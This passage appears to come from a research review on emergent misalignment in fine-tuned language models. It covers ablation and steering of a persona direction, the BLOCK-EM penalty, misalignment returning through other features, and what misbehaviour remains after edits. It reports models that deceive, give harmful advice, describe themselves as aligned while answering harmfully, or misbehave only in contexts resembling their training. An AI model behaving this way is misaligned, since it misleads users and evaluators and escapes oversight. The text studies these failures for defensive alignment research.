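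Very little evidence shows which case is more realistic. Drake and Eberstadt ablated the persona direction in their medical model after training, but they reported only its answers to general questions, not whether it still gave bad medical advice. Nadaf likewise does not report narrow adherence for the model that lost 36.0% of its broad misalignment when the subspace was ablated after training.

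The closest comparison is from Ustaomeroglu and Qu, who include steering a finished model as it answers. They tried steering with SAE latents and with a linear probe, and kept whichever worked better. Across six domains, BLOCK-EM removed more broad misalignment than steering did at a similar level of in-domain adherence. This suggests that suppressing misalignment after training reduces the narrow behavior more than suppressing it during training does. But steering can push activations well past zero, so it could damage the narrow behavior more than ablation would.

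Nadaf also tried removing the persona component from the weights of three finished models. The edit did not reduce broad misalignment in any of them, and where it had a detectable effect, it weakened the narrow behavior more.

Drake and Eberstadt's medical model would be a good one for filling this gap, because ablation roughly halves its broad misalignment without making it less coherent. Researchers could give it held-out medical questions with its own direction ablated, with a random direction ablated, and with no edit. If bad medical advice also fell by half, both behaviors would seem to depend on the direction to a similar extent. If it stayed the same, the ablated model would look safer on general questions, but its medical advice would be just as dangerous as before.

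## How training works around a blocked direction

A language model can become misaligned even while researchers block the features that usually cause misalignment. The training data still contains bad advice, so the loss still rewards the model for giving it, and training can strengthen other features that produce the same advice. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiments, misalignment returned within two passes through the data.

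### How another feature takes over

The fine-tuning loss depends on how probable the model makes the training answers, not on which features make them probable. Suppose two features both make bad advice more likely, and the second is half as effective as the first. If their strengths are a and b, a simple version of the loss is

L = ½(a + 0.5b − 2)²

Both strengths start at zero. Gradient descent changes each in proportion to its effectiveness until the loss reaches zero at a = 1.6 and b = 0.8. If a researcher holds a at zero, b rises to 4 and the loss still falls to zero. This takes five times as long, because the error shrinks at a rate of 0.5² = 0.25 instead of 1² + 0.5² = 1.25. A block could therefore look effective in a short training run but fail in a longer one.

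The example shows how a model can learn bad advice through another feature, but the loss doesn't directly reward misaligned answers to unrelated questions. With BLOCK-EM, the model gives bad advice after one epoch (one pass through the data) but shows little broad misalignment. Broad misalignment may return with further training because, as Soligo and colleagues argue, the general solution is more stable than the narrow one. Training could gradually replace the narrow solution with a general one that uses unblocked features. The BLOCK-EM experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it.

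### The BLOCK-EM penalty

At every training step, Ustaomeroglu and Qu run the model and a frozen copy of the original on the same examples. Let zₖ be the activation of SAE latent k in the model they are training, and z⁰ₖ its activation in the frozen copy. K⁺ is the set of chosen latents that harmful fine-tuning strengthens, and K⁻ is the set that it weakens. The penalty is an average over the tokens of the training answers:

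L_block = mean of [ Σ over K⁺ of max(0, zₖ − z⁰ₖ)² + Σ over K⁻ of max(0, z⁰ₖ − zₖ)² ]

The model then trains on the sum of the ordinary fine-tuning loss and this penalty:

L_total = L_fine-tuning + λ·L_block

The penalty is the sum of the squared distances that the latents have moved in the harmful direction. Movement the other way adds nothing. For example, a latent in K⁺ adds 4 to the penalty if it rises from 1 to 3, but nothing if it falls from 1 to 0. The strength λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the ordinary loss.

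The penalty discourages changes in the penalized latents but doesn't prevent them. Because it squares each change, small changes add little to the loss. An increase of 0.1 in one latent adds only 0.01 before multiplication by λ. Training can also change nearly all the other latents at layer 20 without penalty.

Even within one epoch, blocking a few latents was not enough. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu varied the number of blocked latents from 1 to 20, misalignment fell as the set grew, with a sharp drop at about 13. Penalizing only the three latents added when the set grew from 10 to 13 had a weak effect, so the drop seems to have required blocking enough latents together. This would make sense if the remaining latents can partly replace the blocked ones.

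### The return of misalignment

Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether the effect lasts by keeping the penalty on and training on bad financial advice for more epochs. Misalignment gradually returned, even at high penalty strengths. At λ = 3,000, it reached about 32% after two epochs, which is only about 184 weight updates with 5,900 examples in batches of 64.

For comparison, the one-epoch rates were 40% without the penalty and 21% with a weaker one (λ = 1,000). The longer runs used a constant learning rate, while the one-epoch runs started at twice that rate and decreased it to zero, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, a second epoch clearly undid much of the penalty's benefit.

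The penalty stayed close to zero throughout the longer runs, so the model became misaligned without reactivating the blocked latents. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The latents might have changed their meaning, so that the penalty no longer applied to the same features. Layers after layer 20, which the penalty does not directly constrain, might have learned to produce misalignment. Or earlier layers might have learned to produce it through other features at layer 20.

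There is some evidence against the first two explanations. The autoencoder still reconstructed the layer-20 activations well, so its features had probably not changed much. This evidence is weak, because good reconstruction doesn't show that each latent still has the same effect on behavior. The evidence about the later layers is stronger, because misalignment also returned when layers 21 to 32 were frozen, so it could return without changes to those layers.

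Activation patching gave more direct evidence about where misalignment returns. This technique copies activations from one model into another while it runs. The researchers took the model with 32% misalignment and replaced some of its activations with those of the original model, in two experiments:

- **Prompt tokens.** They replaced the activations for the prompt at one layer and then let the model answer normally. Replacing them at layers before 20 reduced misalignment more than replacing them at layer 20 or later.
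- **Answer tokens.** They replaced the layer-20 activation of each new token as the model generated its answer. Misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals, even though layers 21 to 32 kept their fine-tuned weights.

The later layers therefore can't produce the misalignment without a signal from layer 20 or earlier. The answer-token experiment replaces the whole activation, which is a much larger edit than deleting one direction or a small subspace, so it doesn't show how many features carry the signal.

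Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the replacement features by repeating their latent search on the model in which misalignment had returned. The 20 best latents averaged 14 percentage points on the combined score for inducing and repairing misalignment, compared with 24 for the original set. The new latents have weaker effects individually, like the second feature in the example, but they could still support misalignment together.

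Blocking 100 latents, including the new ones, led to consistently lower misalignment than blocking the original 20, across epochs and penalty strengths. The larger set might work better just because it blocks more features, not because it includes the new latents. In a separate comparison of 15 sets over one epoch, the number of latents mattered much more than which model the researchers had used to find them.

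Blocking larger sets of directions tended to reduce the narrow behavior as well, and a strong penalty on a large set could make training unstable. Adding every replacement direction to the set might eventually stop the model from learning what the data teaches.

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem when they penalized changes in the activations' component along a single trait direction during fine-tuning. According to Nadaf, the penalty failed because training pushed the model to represent the trait "using alternative directions in the activation space". A penalty like this leaves every perpendicular direction free to change, so the model can acquire the trait through those directions while the penalized component stays the same.

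### Steering away from the persona

Steering a model away from a direction during training can make it more misaligned than not steering at all. Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on bad medical advice while steering the activations away from the persona direction. For comparison, they trained other models while steering along random directions of the same length. The table gives misalignment rates over three training seeds.

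| Model | No steering | Away from persona | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.2% | 49.7% | 15.5% to 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.2% | 28.4% | 12.0% |

The single figures are averages, and the range covers the individual seeds. Misalignment rose in every seed at both model sizes, so the increase is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. It also rose with steering strength. In the first 7B run, the rate was 24.0% without steering, 37.8% at strength 2 and 51.2% at strength 4.

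Steering in a random direction left misalignment at or below the baseline in every 7B run and below it in every 32B run. Disturbing the activations therefore doesn't explain why steering away from the persona increased misalignment. At 32B, steering away from the persona gave 9 points more misalignment than no steering and about 16 points more than random steering.

Drake and Eberstadt interpret this as compensation. The persona is only a shortcut for learning to write insecure code, and the model can learn the task without it, but it is part of what the model learns from bad medical advice. In the medical case, steering away from the persona works against the training data, so the model learns to move further along the persona direction to compensate.

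Suppose that fitting the medical data requires a component of 3 along the persona direction. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to produce 3. If researchers subtract 4 on every training pass, the weights have to produce 7 to leave the same 3. When the subtraction stops, the model would have a component of 7 and be more misaligned than if it had been trained without steering.

Preventive steering, which Kaczér and colleagues used to reduce broad misalignment, does the opposite by adding to the component during training. If the required component is 3 and steering adds 4, the weights only have to produce −1, which is what remains when the steering stops.

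Drake and Eberstadt also tried steering toward the persona while fully fine-tuning the 32B model on insecure code. The misalignment rate was 0.50% both with and without this steering, and 0.58% with steering along a random direction. They conclude that pushing a model along the persona direction during full fine-tuning isn't enough to make it broadly misaligned. But if training compensates for steering, a push toward the persona should reduce the learned component. The misalignment rate was already so low that a further reduction would have been hard to detect, so this result is also consistent with compensation.

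### Subtraction and projection

Signed subtraction takes the same vector, αd̂, away from every activation, so the weights can cancel the edit completely by producing an extra αd̂. Earlier layers can learn to do this because the gradient passes through the subtraction unchanged. The same compensation does not work against projection ablation, which removes whatever component the weights produce along d̂.

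Projection sets the activation's component along the persona direction to zero, whatever its original value. Increasing that component before the projection therefore can't reduce the loss, and earlier layers get no training signal through that direction. Training can still use other directions or restore the component in a later layer.

Drake and Eberstadt take their result as a warning that removing the direction can backfire when the training data is overtly harmful. Nadaf instead attributes the reversal to signed subtraction and points out that projection reduced misalignment in the same kind of medical model. That comparison is not quite fair, because the projection was applied after training, while the steering was applied during training.

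Stronger evidence for Nadaf's explanation is that projecting out the persona subspace during training prevented misalignment from both risky financial advice and extreme-sports advice. Both datasets are overtly harmful, so overt harm alone does not make removal backfire. However, Nadaf used LoRA and removed up to four directions per layer, and either difference could have affected the result. The missing experiment is to project out a single persona direction throughout full fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

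The projection also kept misalignment low during longer training. After two epochs, Nadaf's model gave misaligned answers 0.024% of the time, compared with 25.3% after two epochs of ordinary training. An average of 0.024% over 83 questions is what we would see if one question got one misaligned answer out of 50 and the others got none. Ordinary training had reached 30.0% after a quarter of an epoch, so a replacement that took five times as long to form, as in the earlier example, should have appeared well before the end of the second epoch.

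Hard projection may work where soft penalties fail because it prevents the small violations that a penalty allows. But BLOCK-EM also lets the model learn bad financial advice, whereas Nadaf's projected model still gave none after two epochs. The projection may therefore have held because it blocked nearly every way of fitting the harmful data, rather than because it was exact. Applying a penalty and a projection to the same subspace in the same model would help separate these explanations.

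### Blocking the weights instead of the activations

A model can still use a direction even when its weights are kept from learning to write along it. Nadaf trained only the matrices that write to the residual stream and removed any weight change along the persona subspace at every step. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the restriction. When the matrices could change only along the subspace, the rate was 11.5%.

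Training could probably still strengthen the persona indirectly through the restricted matrices. Their original weights already write along the persona directions to some extent, and some changes to their input make them write more. Training can produce those changes through an earlier layer without altering how any matrix maps its input onto the blocked directions.

Soligo and colleagues found a similar gap between weights and activations, which Nadaf discusses. A rank-1 adapter wrote a direction whose cosine similarity with the mean-difference direction was only 0.04, but later layers brought its effect closer to that direction, with a similarity of 0.42 by layer 40. Removing the mean-difference direction from an adapter's weight update reduced misalignment only from 17% to 13%. Removing it from the activations at every layer reduced misalignment to 0.25%, so this single direction carried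 nearly all of the misaligned behavior in that model.

Nadaf tried three edits to finished weights. Each one changes a matrix W that writes to the residual stream into

W′ = W − UUᵀW

so that the matrix can no longer write along the columns of U. The edits differ in the directions they delete and in the model they change.

Removing the persona component from three misaligned fine-tunes was unsuccessful. There was little to remove, because that component is only about 0.3% of the update. Another edit was meant to delete a general misaligned disposition from the original model without damaging its ability to write villains. The log-probability margin for misaligned answers fell by 0.23 nats, while the margin for playing bad characters fell by 0.46 nats. The difference between the two could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the edit was selective.

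The sharpest edit deleted up to twelve persona directions from two matrices in each of layers 18, 24 and 30 of the original model. Nadaf then tested whether the edit had removed the misaligned disposition or only suppressed it.

### A test for suppression

A low misalignment rate can't distinguish removal from suppression. The mechanism may be gone, or it may still be there and need only a particular prompt to activate it. Nadaf's test measures how hard it is to bring the behavior back:

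1. Add the persona direction to the activations of the original and edited models in increasing doses. A dose of 0.15 adds a vector 15% as long as a typical activation at each of the three layers.
2. At each dose, measure how far the log-probability margin for misaligned answers rises above the same model's margin at zero dose.
3. Find the onset, the smallest dose that raises the margin by more than 4 nats. If the edit removed the mechanism, the edited model should need a larger dose or respond less to each increase.
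4. Extract the persona subspace again from the edited model, to check whether the representation has moved to other directions.

The onset was 0.15 in both models. The margin rose slightly faster in the edited model, at 76.4 nats per unit of dose compared with 62.9 in the original. A random direction never reached the onset. When Nadaf extracted the persona subspace again, about 97% of it lay inside the subspace that the edit had cleared.

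This happened without any further training. The model has 96 matrices that write to the residual stream, and the edit changed only six, so the other 90 could still write along the cleared directions. The 97% measures the new subspace's orientation, not the strength of its signal, so the edit could have weakened the persona component considerably and still produced this result.

Nadaf concludes that the edit suppressed the disposition instead of removing it. The dose test is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because it adds the persona direction to the residual stream. An edit that stops matrices from writing the direction can't block a vector that researchers add themselves, and the unedited later layers will probably respond to it much as before. Misbehavior could therefore begin at the same dose even if the model could no longer activate the persona on its own.

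The doses were also 0.075 apart, so the test could have missed a near doubling of the true onset, from just above 0.075 in the original model to just below 0.15 in the edited one. Nadaf measured the probability of prepared answers in a model that had never been misaligned. The test would be more relevant to repair if it compared freely generated answers from a misaligned fine-tune before and after the edit.

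All three edits also take directions from activations and delete them from the weights' output, although results from Soligo and colleagues suggest that harmful updates often produce output along quite different directions. The eight output directions that Nadaf found in the weight updates of several misaligned models might be a better target. After ordinary harmful training, these directions accounted for 17.1% of the squared size of the new adapters' output side, compared with 0.16% expected by chance.

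Nadaf restricted changes along those eight directions during training but never deleted them from a finished model. Another untested option is to use backpropagation to find the weight changes that most affect the persona component, and edit those. The three failures are good evidence against copying a direction from activations into a weight edit, but they don't rule out a better-targeted weight edit.

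## What the remaining misbehavior looks like

Very little direct evidence shows how a misaligned model misbehaves after ablation. The ablation experiments mainly measured overall rates of misaligned answers, which can't show whether the remaining answers are milder than before or harmful in a different way. More detailed studies of misaligned models that haven't been ablated suggest what these rates could leave out.

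### Direct evidence from ablated models

Before ablation, Drake and Eberstadt's medical model misbehaved across the eight standard questions. Ablation lowered its overall rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, which could have happened in different ways. The rate could have roughly halved on every question. Or, if all eight questions started with similar rates, it could have fallen to zero on four and stayed the same on the other four, for an overall rate of 10.7%. A uniform drop would suggest a weaker form of the same misbehavior, while an uneven one would suggest that some questions lead to misaligned answers even without the persona direction.

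Before ablation, the misalignment rate of Nadaf's fine-tune ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. Ablating the persona subspace while the model answered removed 36.0% of the misalignment, but it is hard to tell which questions account for the drop. Nadaf sampled 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions but only four to each of the other 75, where a fall from two misaligned answers to one could easily be chance.

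Comparing the severity of misaligned answers before and after an edit can also mislead. Suppose ten answers score 5 for alignment and ten score 25, and an edit raises every score by 10. Ten answers now score 35 and no longer count as misaligned, and the other ten score 15. The misaligned answers averaged 15 before the edit and still average 15 after it, so the remaining ones look just as severe even though every answer improved.

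The full distribution of scores avoids this problem. When Nadaf removed the subspace during fine-tuning, nearly all the alignment scores moved to a single high peak, so the edit did more than remove the worst answers. That model had no misaligned answers left. The best hint that remaining misbehavior can be milder comes from the Llama-3.3-70B steering experiment, where many answers crossed the threshold but still scored far below the original model's.

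### Changes in eight kinds of misbehavior

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* introduces EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misbehavior separately. The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen datasets, and did not ablate any of the 104 resulting models. EMERGE has 3,202 test items, about 400 per behavior, and excludes items from the domain of a model's training data. If r is the original model's rate of a behavior and r′ is the fine-tuned model's rate, the score is

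shift = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means the fine-tuned model misbehaves every time. The table gives the average shift over the thirteen datasets for four of the models. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Behavior | Ministral-3-14B | Llama-3.3-70B | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.730 | 0.406 | 0.271 | 0.001 |
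| Sycophancy | 0.438 | 0.127 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Deception | 0.641 | 0.446 | 0.583 | 0.425 |
| Dangerous content | 0.643 | 0.275 | 0.105 | 0.032 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.462 | 0.354 | 0.254 | 0.066 |
| Abusive and toxic content | 0.644 | 0.311 | 0.162 | 0.046 |
| Discrimination | 0.698 | 0.333 | 0.224 | 0.014 |
| CBRN risk | 0.176 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.000 |
| Overall | 0.565 | 0.306 | 0.217 | 0.079 |

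Gemma-4-31B looks almost unaffected overall, but its deception shift is nearly as large as Llama-3.3-70B's. The original models already had deception rates of 46% to 70%, so a shift of 0.425 is a rise of only 13 to 23 percentage points, which is still substantial.

The usual eight questions can miss such changes completely. Across the eight models, training on insecure code gave an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on those questions, but an average shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Training on a misaligned mathematics dataset also gave a rate of 0.00, with a shift of 0.31 in deception.

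The overall rate is still a reasonable guide to the total amount of change. Its rank correlation with the average shift was 0.84 across the 104 fine-tunes. It is a much weaker guide to which behaviors changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. The median of each pair's largest difference was 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the researchers tested the same fine-tune on different samples of items.

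Fine-tunes with the same misbehavior rate had the most similar profiles when that rate was high, around 45%, and differed more at low and moderate rates. The rate for Drake and Eberstadt's medical model is well below 45% both before and after ablation, so its remaining 9.8% could correspond to many different profiles.

The eight questions may also affect which misbehavior an ablation removes, because Drake and Eberstadt compute their mean-difference persona direction from answers to them. In EMERGE, the rate of misaligned answers to the same questions explains 79% of the variation in anti-human sentiment between fine-tunes, but only 28% of the variation in deception. If misaligned answers to these questions rarely involve deception, the persona direction may contain little of what causes deception. Ablating it would then leave deception largely intact, and testing the edited model on the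 same eight questions would not reveal the remaining deception.

EMERGE scores deception by comparing answers with a reference answer or known fact, so a model that has lost knowledge could score worse without becoming more deceptive. This is most plausible for Ministral-3-14B and Gemma-3-4B, which lost about six points on capability tests, while Gemma-4-31B had no measurable loss. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run, so some differences between profiles could also be specific to a run.

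### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

A model's description of itself may not match its behavior. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (April 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six harmful datasets, without ablation. The study scored each model's answers to 350 questions for harm. It also showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled more.

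The models trained on medical, financial and sports advice chose the misaligned description of themselves 96% to 100% of the time. The models trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice always chose the aligned description, although they also gave harmful answers. When the researchers kept only the most harmful of ten answers to each question, 65% of the kept answers were harmful for the code model, 92% for the legal model and 97% for the security model, compared with 87% to 93% for the medical, financial and sports models.

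In another test, each model was shown one of its own answers next to an alternative with the opposite level of harm, and chose the one it would be more likely to give. The financial model chose its own very harmful answers 99% of the time. The insecure-code model chose its own answer 97% of the time when that answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. Fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-70B split into the same two groups, but less sharply.

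In a preliminary analysis of the activations, a direction for harmful behavior was nearly at right angles to a direction for self-assessment in every model. This could be a problem for an "evil" direction that researchers obtain by asking a model to play an evil assistant, because it may combine the two.

Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for harmful behavior and the second for the model calling itself misaligned, and the evil direction is (1, 1)/√2. A harmful model that calls itself misaligned might have the activation (4, 4), which ablation turns into (0, 0). A harmful model that calls itself aligned might have (4, −2), which ablation turns into (3, −3). Three quarters of the harmful component remains, but the model now calls itself aligned even more strongly, so asking it about its values would wrongly suggest that the edit had worked.

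This probably isn't why Drake and Eberstadt's trait-based vector failed to repair their medical model, since the medical model in the self-description experiments called itself misaligned. The risk is greater for models trained on code, legal advice or security advice.

### The loss of stable characters

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They had models from four families play 100 characters and rate the 30 items of a moral questionnaire from 0 to 5, ten times per item. They repeated the test after fine-tuning the models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, including those from a second test, a personality questionnaire rated from 1 to 5.

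| Measure in GPT-4o | Original | Secure code | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest or highest possible rating, moral questionnaire | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Lowest or highest possible rating, personality questionnaire | 29.8% | 27.1% | 60.4% |
| Repeated moral ratings that differ by at least four points | 0 of 3,000 | 2 of 3,000 | 109 of 3,000 |

After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave more extreme ratings, and sometimes nearly opposite ones when the same character answered the same item again. A general loss of ability is unlikely to be the cause, because none of the four families had a detectable drop on a broad knowledge test, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple lookup task with the same answer format.

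However, training on harmless data causes much of the instability. Across the four families, a measure of consistency between repeated ratings fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and 60% after training on secure code. In two Qwen models, consistency fell by 38% to 47% after training on harmful advice and by 26% after training on good medical advice.

Costa and Vicente also recorded activations from Qwen3-235B while it played 1,000 characters. The activations varied along fewer effective dimensions in the model trained on insecure code than in the original model or the one trained on secure code, most clearly in the final layers.

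If harmful fine-tuning erases differences between characters, removing an evil direction would not restore them. Suppose the original model represents two characters as (0, 1) and (0, 5), where the first number measures evil, and fine-tuning changes both to (3, 3). Ablating the evil direction gives (0, 3) for both, so the model still represents the two characters identically. The edited model might be less consistently malicious but still alternate between sensible and extreme answers.

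An overall misalignment rate doesn't show whether a model misbehaves steadily on a few questions or erratically on many. A model with a 10% rate could give misaligned answers every time to 10% of questions, or 10% of the time to every question. With ten answers per question, the steady model would give at least one misaligned answer to 10% of the questions, and the erratic model to about 65%. The six Qwen fine-tunes in the self-description experiments were at least partly erratic, because each gave a harmful answer to more of the questions over ten attempts than in a single attempt.

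### Misbehavior close to the training data

The remaining misalignment may occur mostly on prompts that resemble the training data. This hypothesis is based on Li and colleagues' finding that an unedited model's answers tended to be less harmful the further the prompt was from the training data (average rank correlation of −0.73).

Li and colleagues used 822 real user prompts, chosen because a model told to be evil could answer them harmfully. They ran each prompt through the original model, took the activation at the last token, and measured its cosine distance to the average activation for the training prompts. For the original models' answers, the correlation with distance was only −0.07, so the pattern comes from the harmful fine-tuning.

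The correlation between distance and harm is probably weaker than −0.73 for individual prompts. Li and colleagues averaged harm scores over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which reduces noise, and reported the correlation from the layer where it was strongest. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, nearby prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which could explain part of the correlation.

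The remaining misbehavior might occur mostly on prompts similar to the training data. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever an internal signal exceeds 2, and the signal is 6 on prompts similar to the training data and 3 on less similar ones. If ablating the persona direction halves the signal on all prompts, it falls to 3 and 1.5, so only the similar prompts still get harmful answers. But the result could be the reverse if the persona direction contributes most of the signal on similar prompts and other features contribute most of it on less similar ones.

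Measuring the correlation before and after ablation would test the hypothesis. The eight standard questions are too few, since a rank correlation over eight points needs a magnitude of about 0.74 to be unlikely by chance. Li and colleagues' 822 prompts would work much better.

### Misbehavior that depends on context

A model can also pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when the context resembles its training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) reports this for three methods of reducing emergent misalignment, none of which involves ablation. The methods are mixing harmless data into the harmful training set, training on harmless data afterward, and inoculation, which presents the bad behavior as legitimate during training.

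The mixing experiments combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The eight standard questions were then asked both normally and in a format that resembled the coding tasks.

| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Standard questions | Similar format to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
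| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

These rates are averages over three training runs. The effect also occurred when the harmful and harmless data had the same form. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and was as accurate as the original model on a test of truthfulness. But when the questions had a fishing or maritime theme, its misalignment rate reached 8.7% on one of them.

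Some models still misbehaved in coding contexts after further training on 10,000 harmless examples. Inoculation eliminated misalignment on ordinary tests but left some in contexts similar to the training prompts. Drake and Eberstadt's inoculated model, which gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, might therefore still misbehave in such contexts.

Ablating a finished model is less likely than training on mixed data to create a new dependence on context. Training on mixed data rewards a model for behaving well in one context and badly in another, whereas ablation applies the same operation to every token and the model learns nothing from it. But ablation could preserve an existing dependence, for example if features specific to medical questions can cause harmful answers without the persona direction.

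Nadaf's results suggest that context can also undo a weight edit. Nadaf deleted persona directions from some of the original model's weights, then added a prompt similar to those used for inoculation. The log-probability margin for misaligned answers rose above the threshold that marked the return of misalignment in the dose test. This is weak evidence about ablation in a misaligned model, because Nadaf tested only one condition, in a model without harmful fine-tuning.

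Harmless fine-tuning can make behavior depend on context too. In an informal experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on 10,000 mostly harmless conversations. Its misalignment rate was then 5.0% with the system prompt from training and 2.1% when the part of that prompt naming the model was removed. The original model's rate was zero in both cases. Researchers who test an ablated model in a special context therefore also need to measure the floor there.

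### How to describe a remainder

A proper description would compare four versions of a model: the unedited misaligned model, the same model with its own direction ablated, the same model with a matched control direction ablated, and a model trained on harmless data. For each version, researchers could measure:

- **Severity and spread.** They would report the full distribution of alignment scores and a separate rate for each question, with at least 50 answers per question.
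- **Kinds of misbehavior.** EMERGE's eight behaviors would show whether the edit had removed some and left others. With 400 independent items and a rate near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between two versions is about 7 percentage points.
- **Self-description.** The model would choose between descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned system, and researchers would compare its choices with how harmful its answers are.
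- **Consistency.** Repeated answers to the same question, with and without an assigned character, would show whether the misbehavior is steady or erratic.
- **Distance and context.** The prompts would range from very similar to the training data to completely unrelated. Researchers would also repeat the general questions in contexts that resemble training, and report answers within the training domain separately.

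People should also read the answers. Only about 78 of Drake and Eberstadt's 800 answers after ablation (9.8%) were misaligned, compared with about 171 before it. Several readers could classify all of these by type and severity in a few days, without knowing which version of the model produced each one. They should also read answers that score just above the threshold, since an edit may have moved harmful answers there. If the types and severity were similar before and after ablation, the remainder would probably be the same misbehavior at a lower rate. If mostly deceptive answers remained, for example, researchers could estimate a new direction from them and test whether ablating that direction too removes them.
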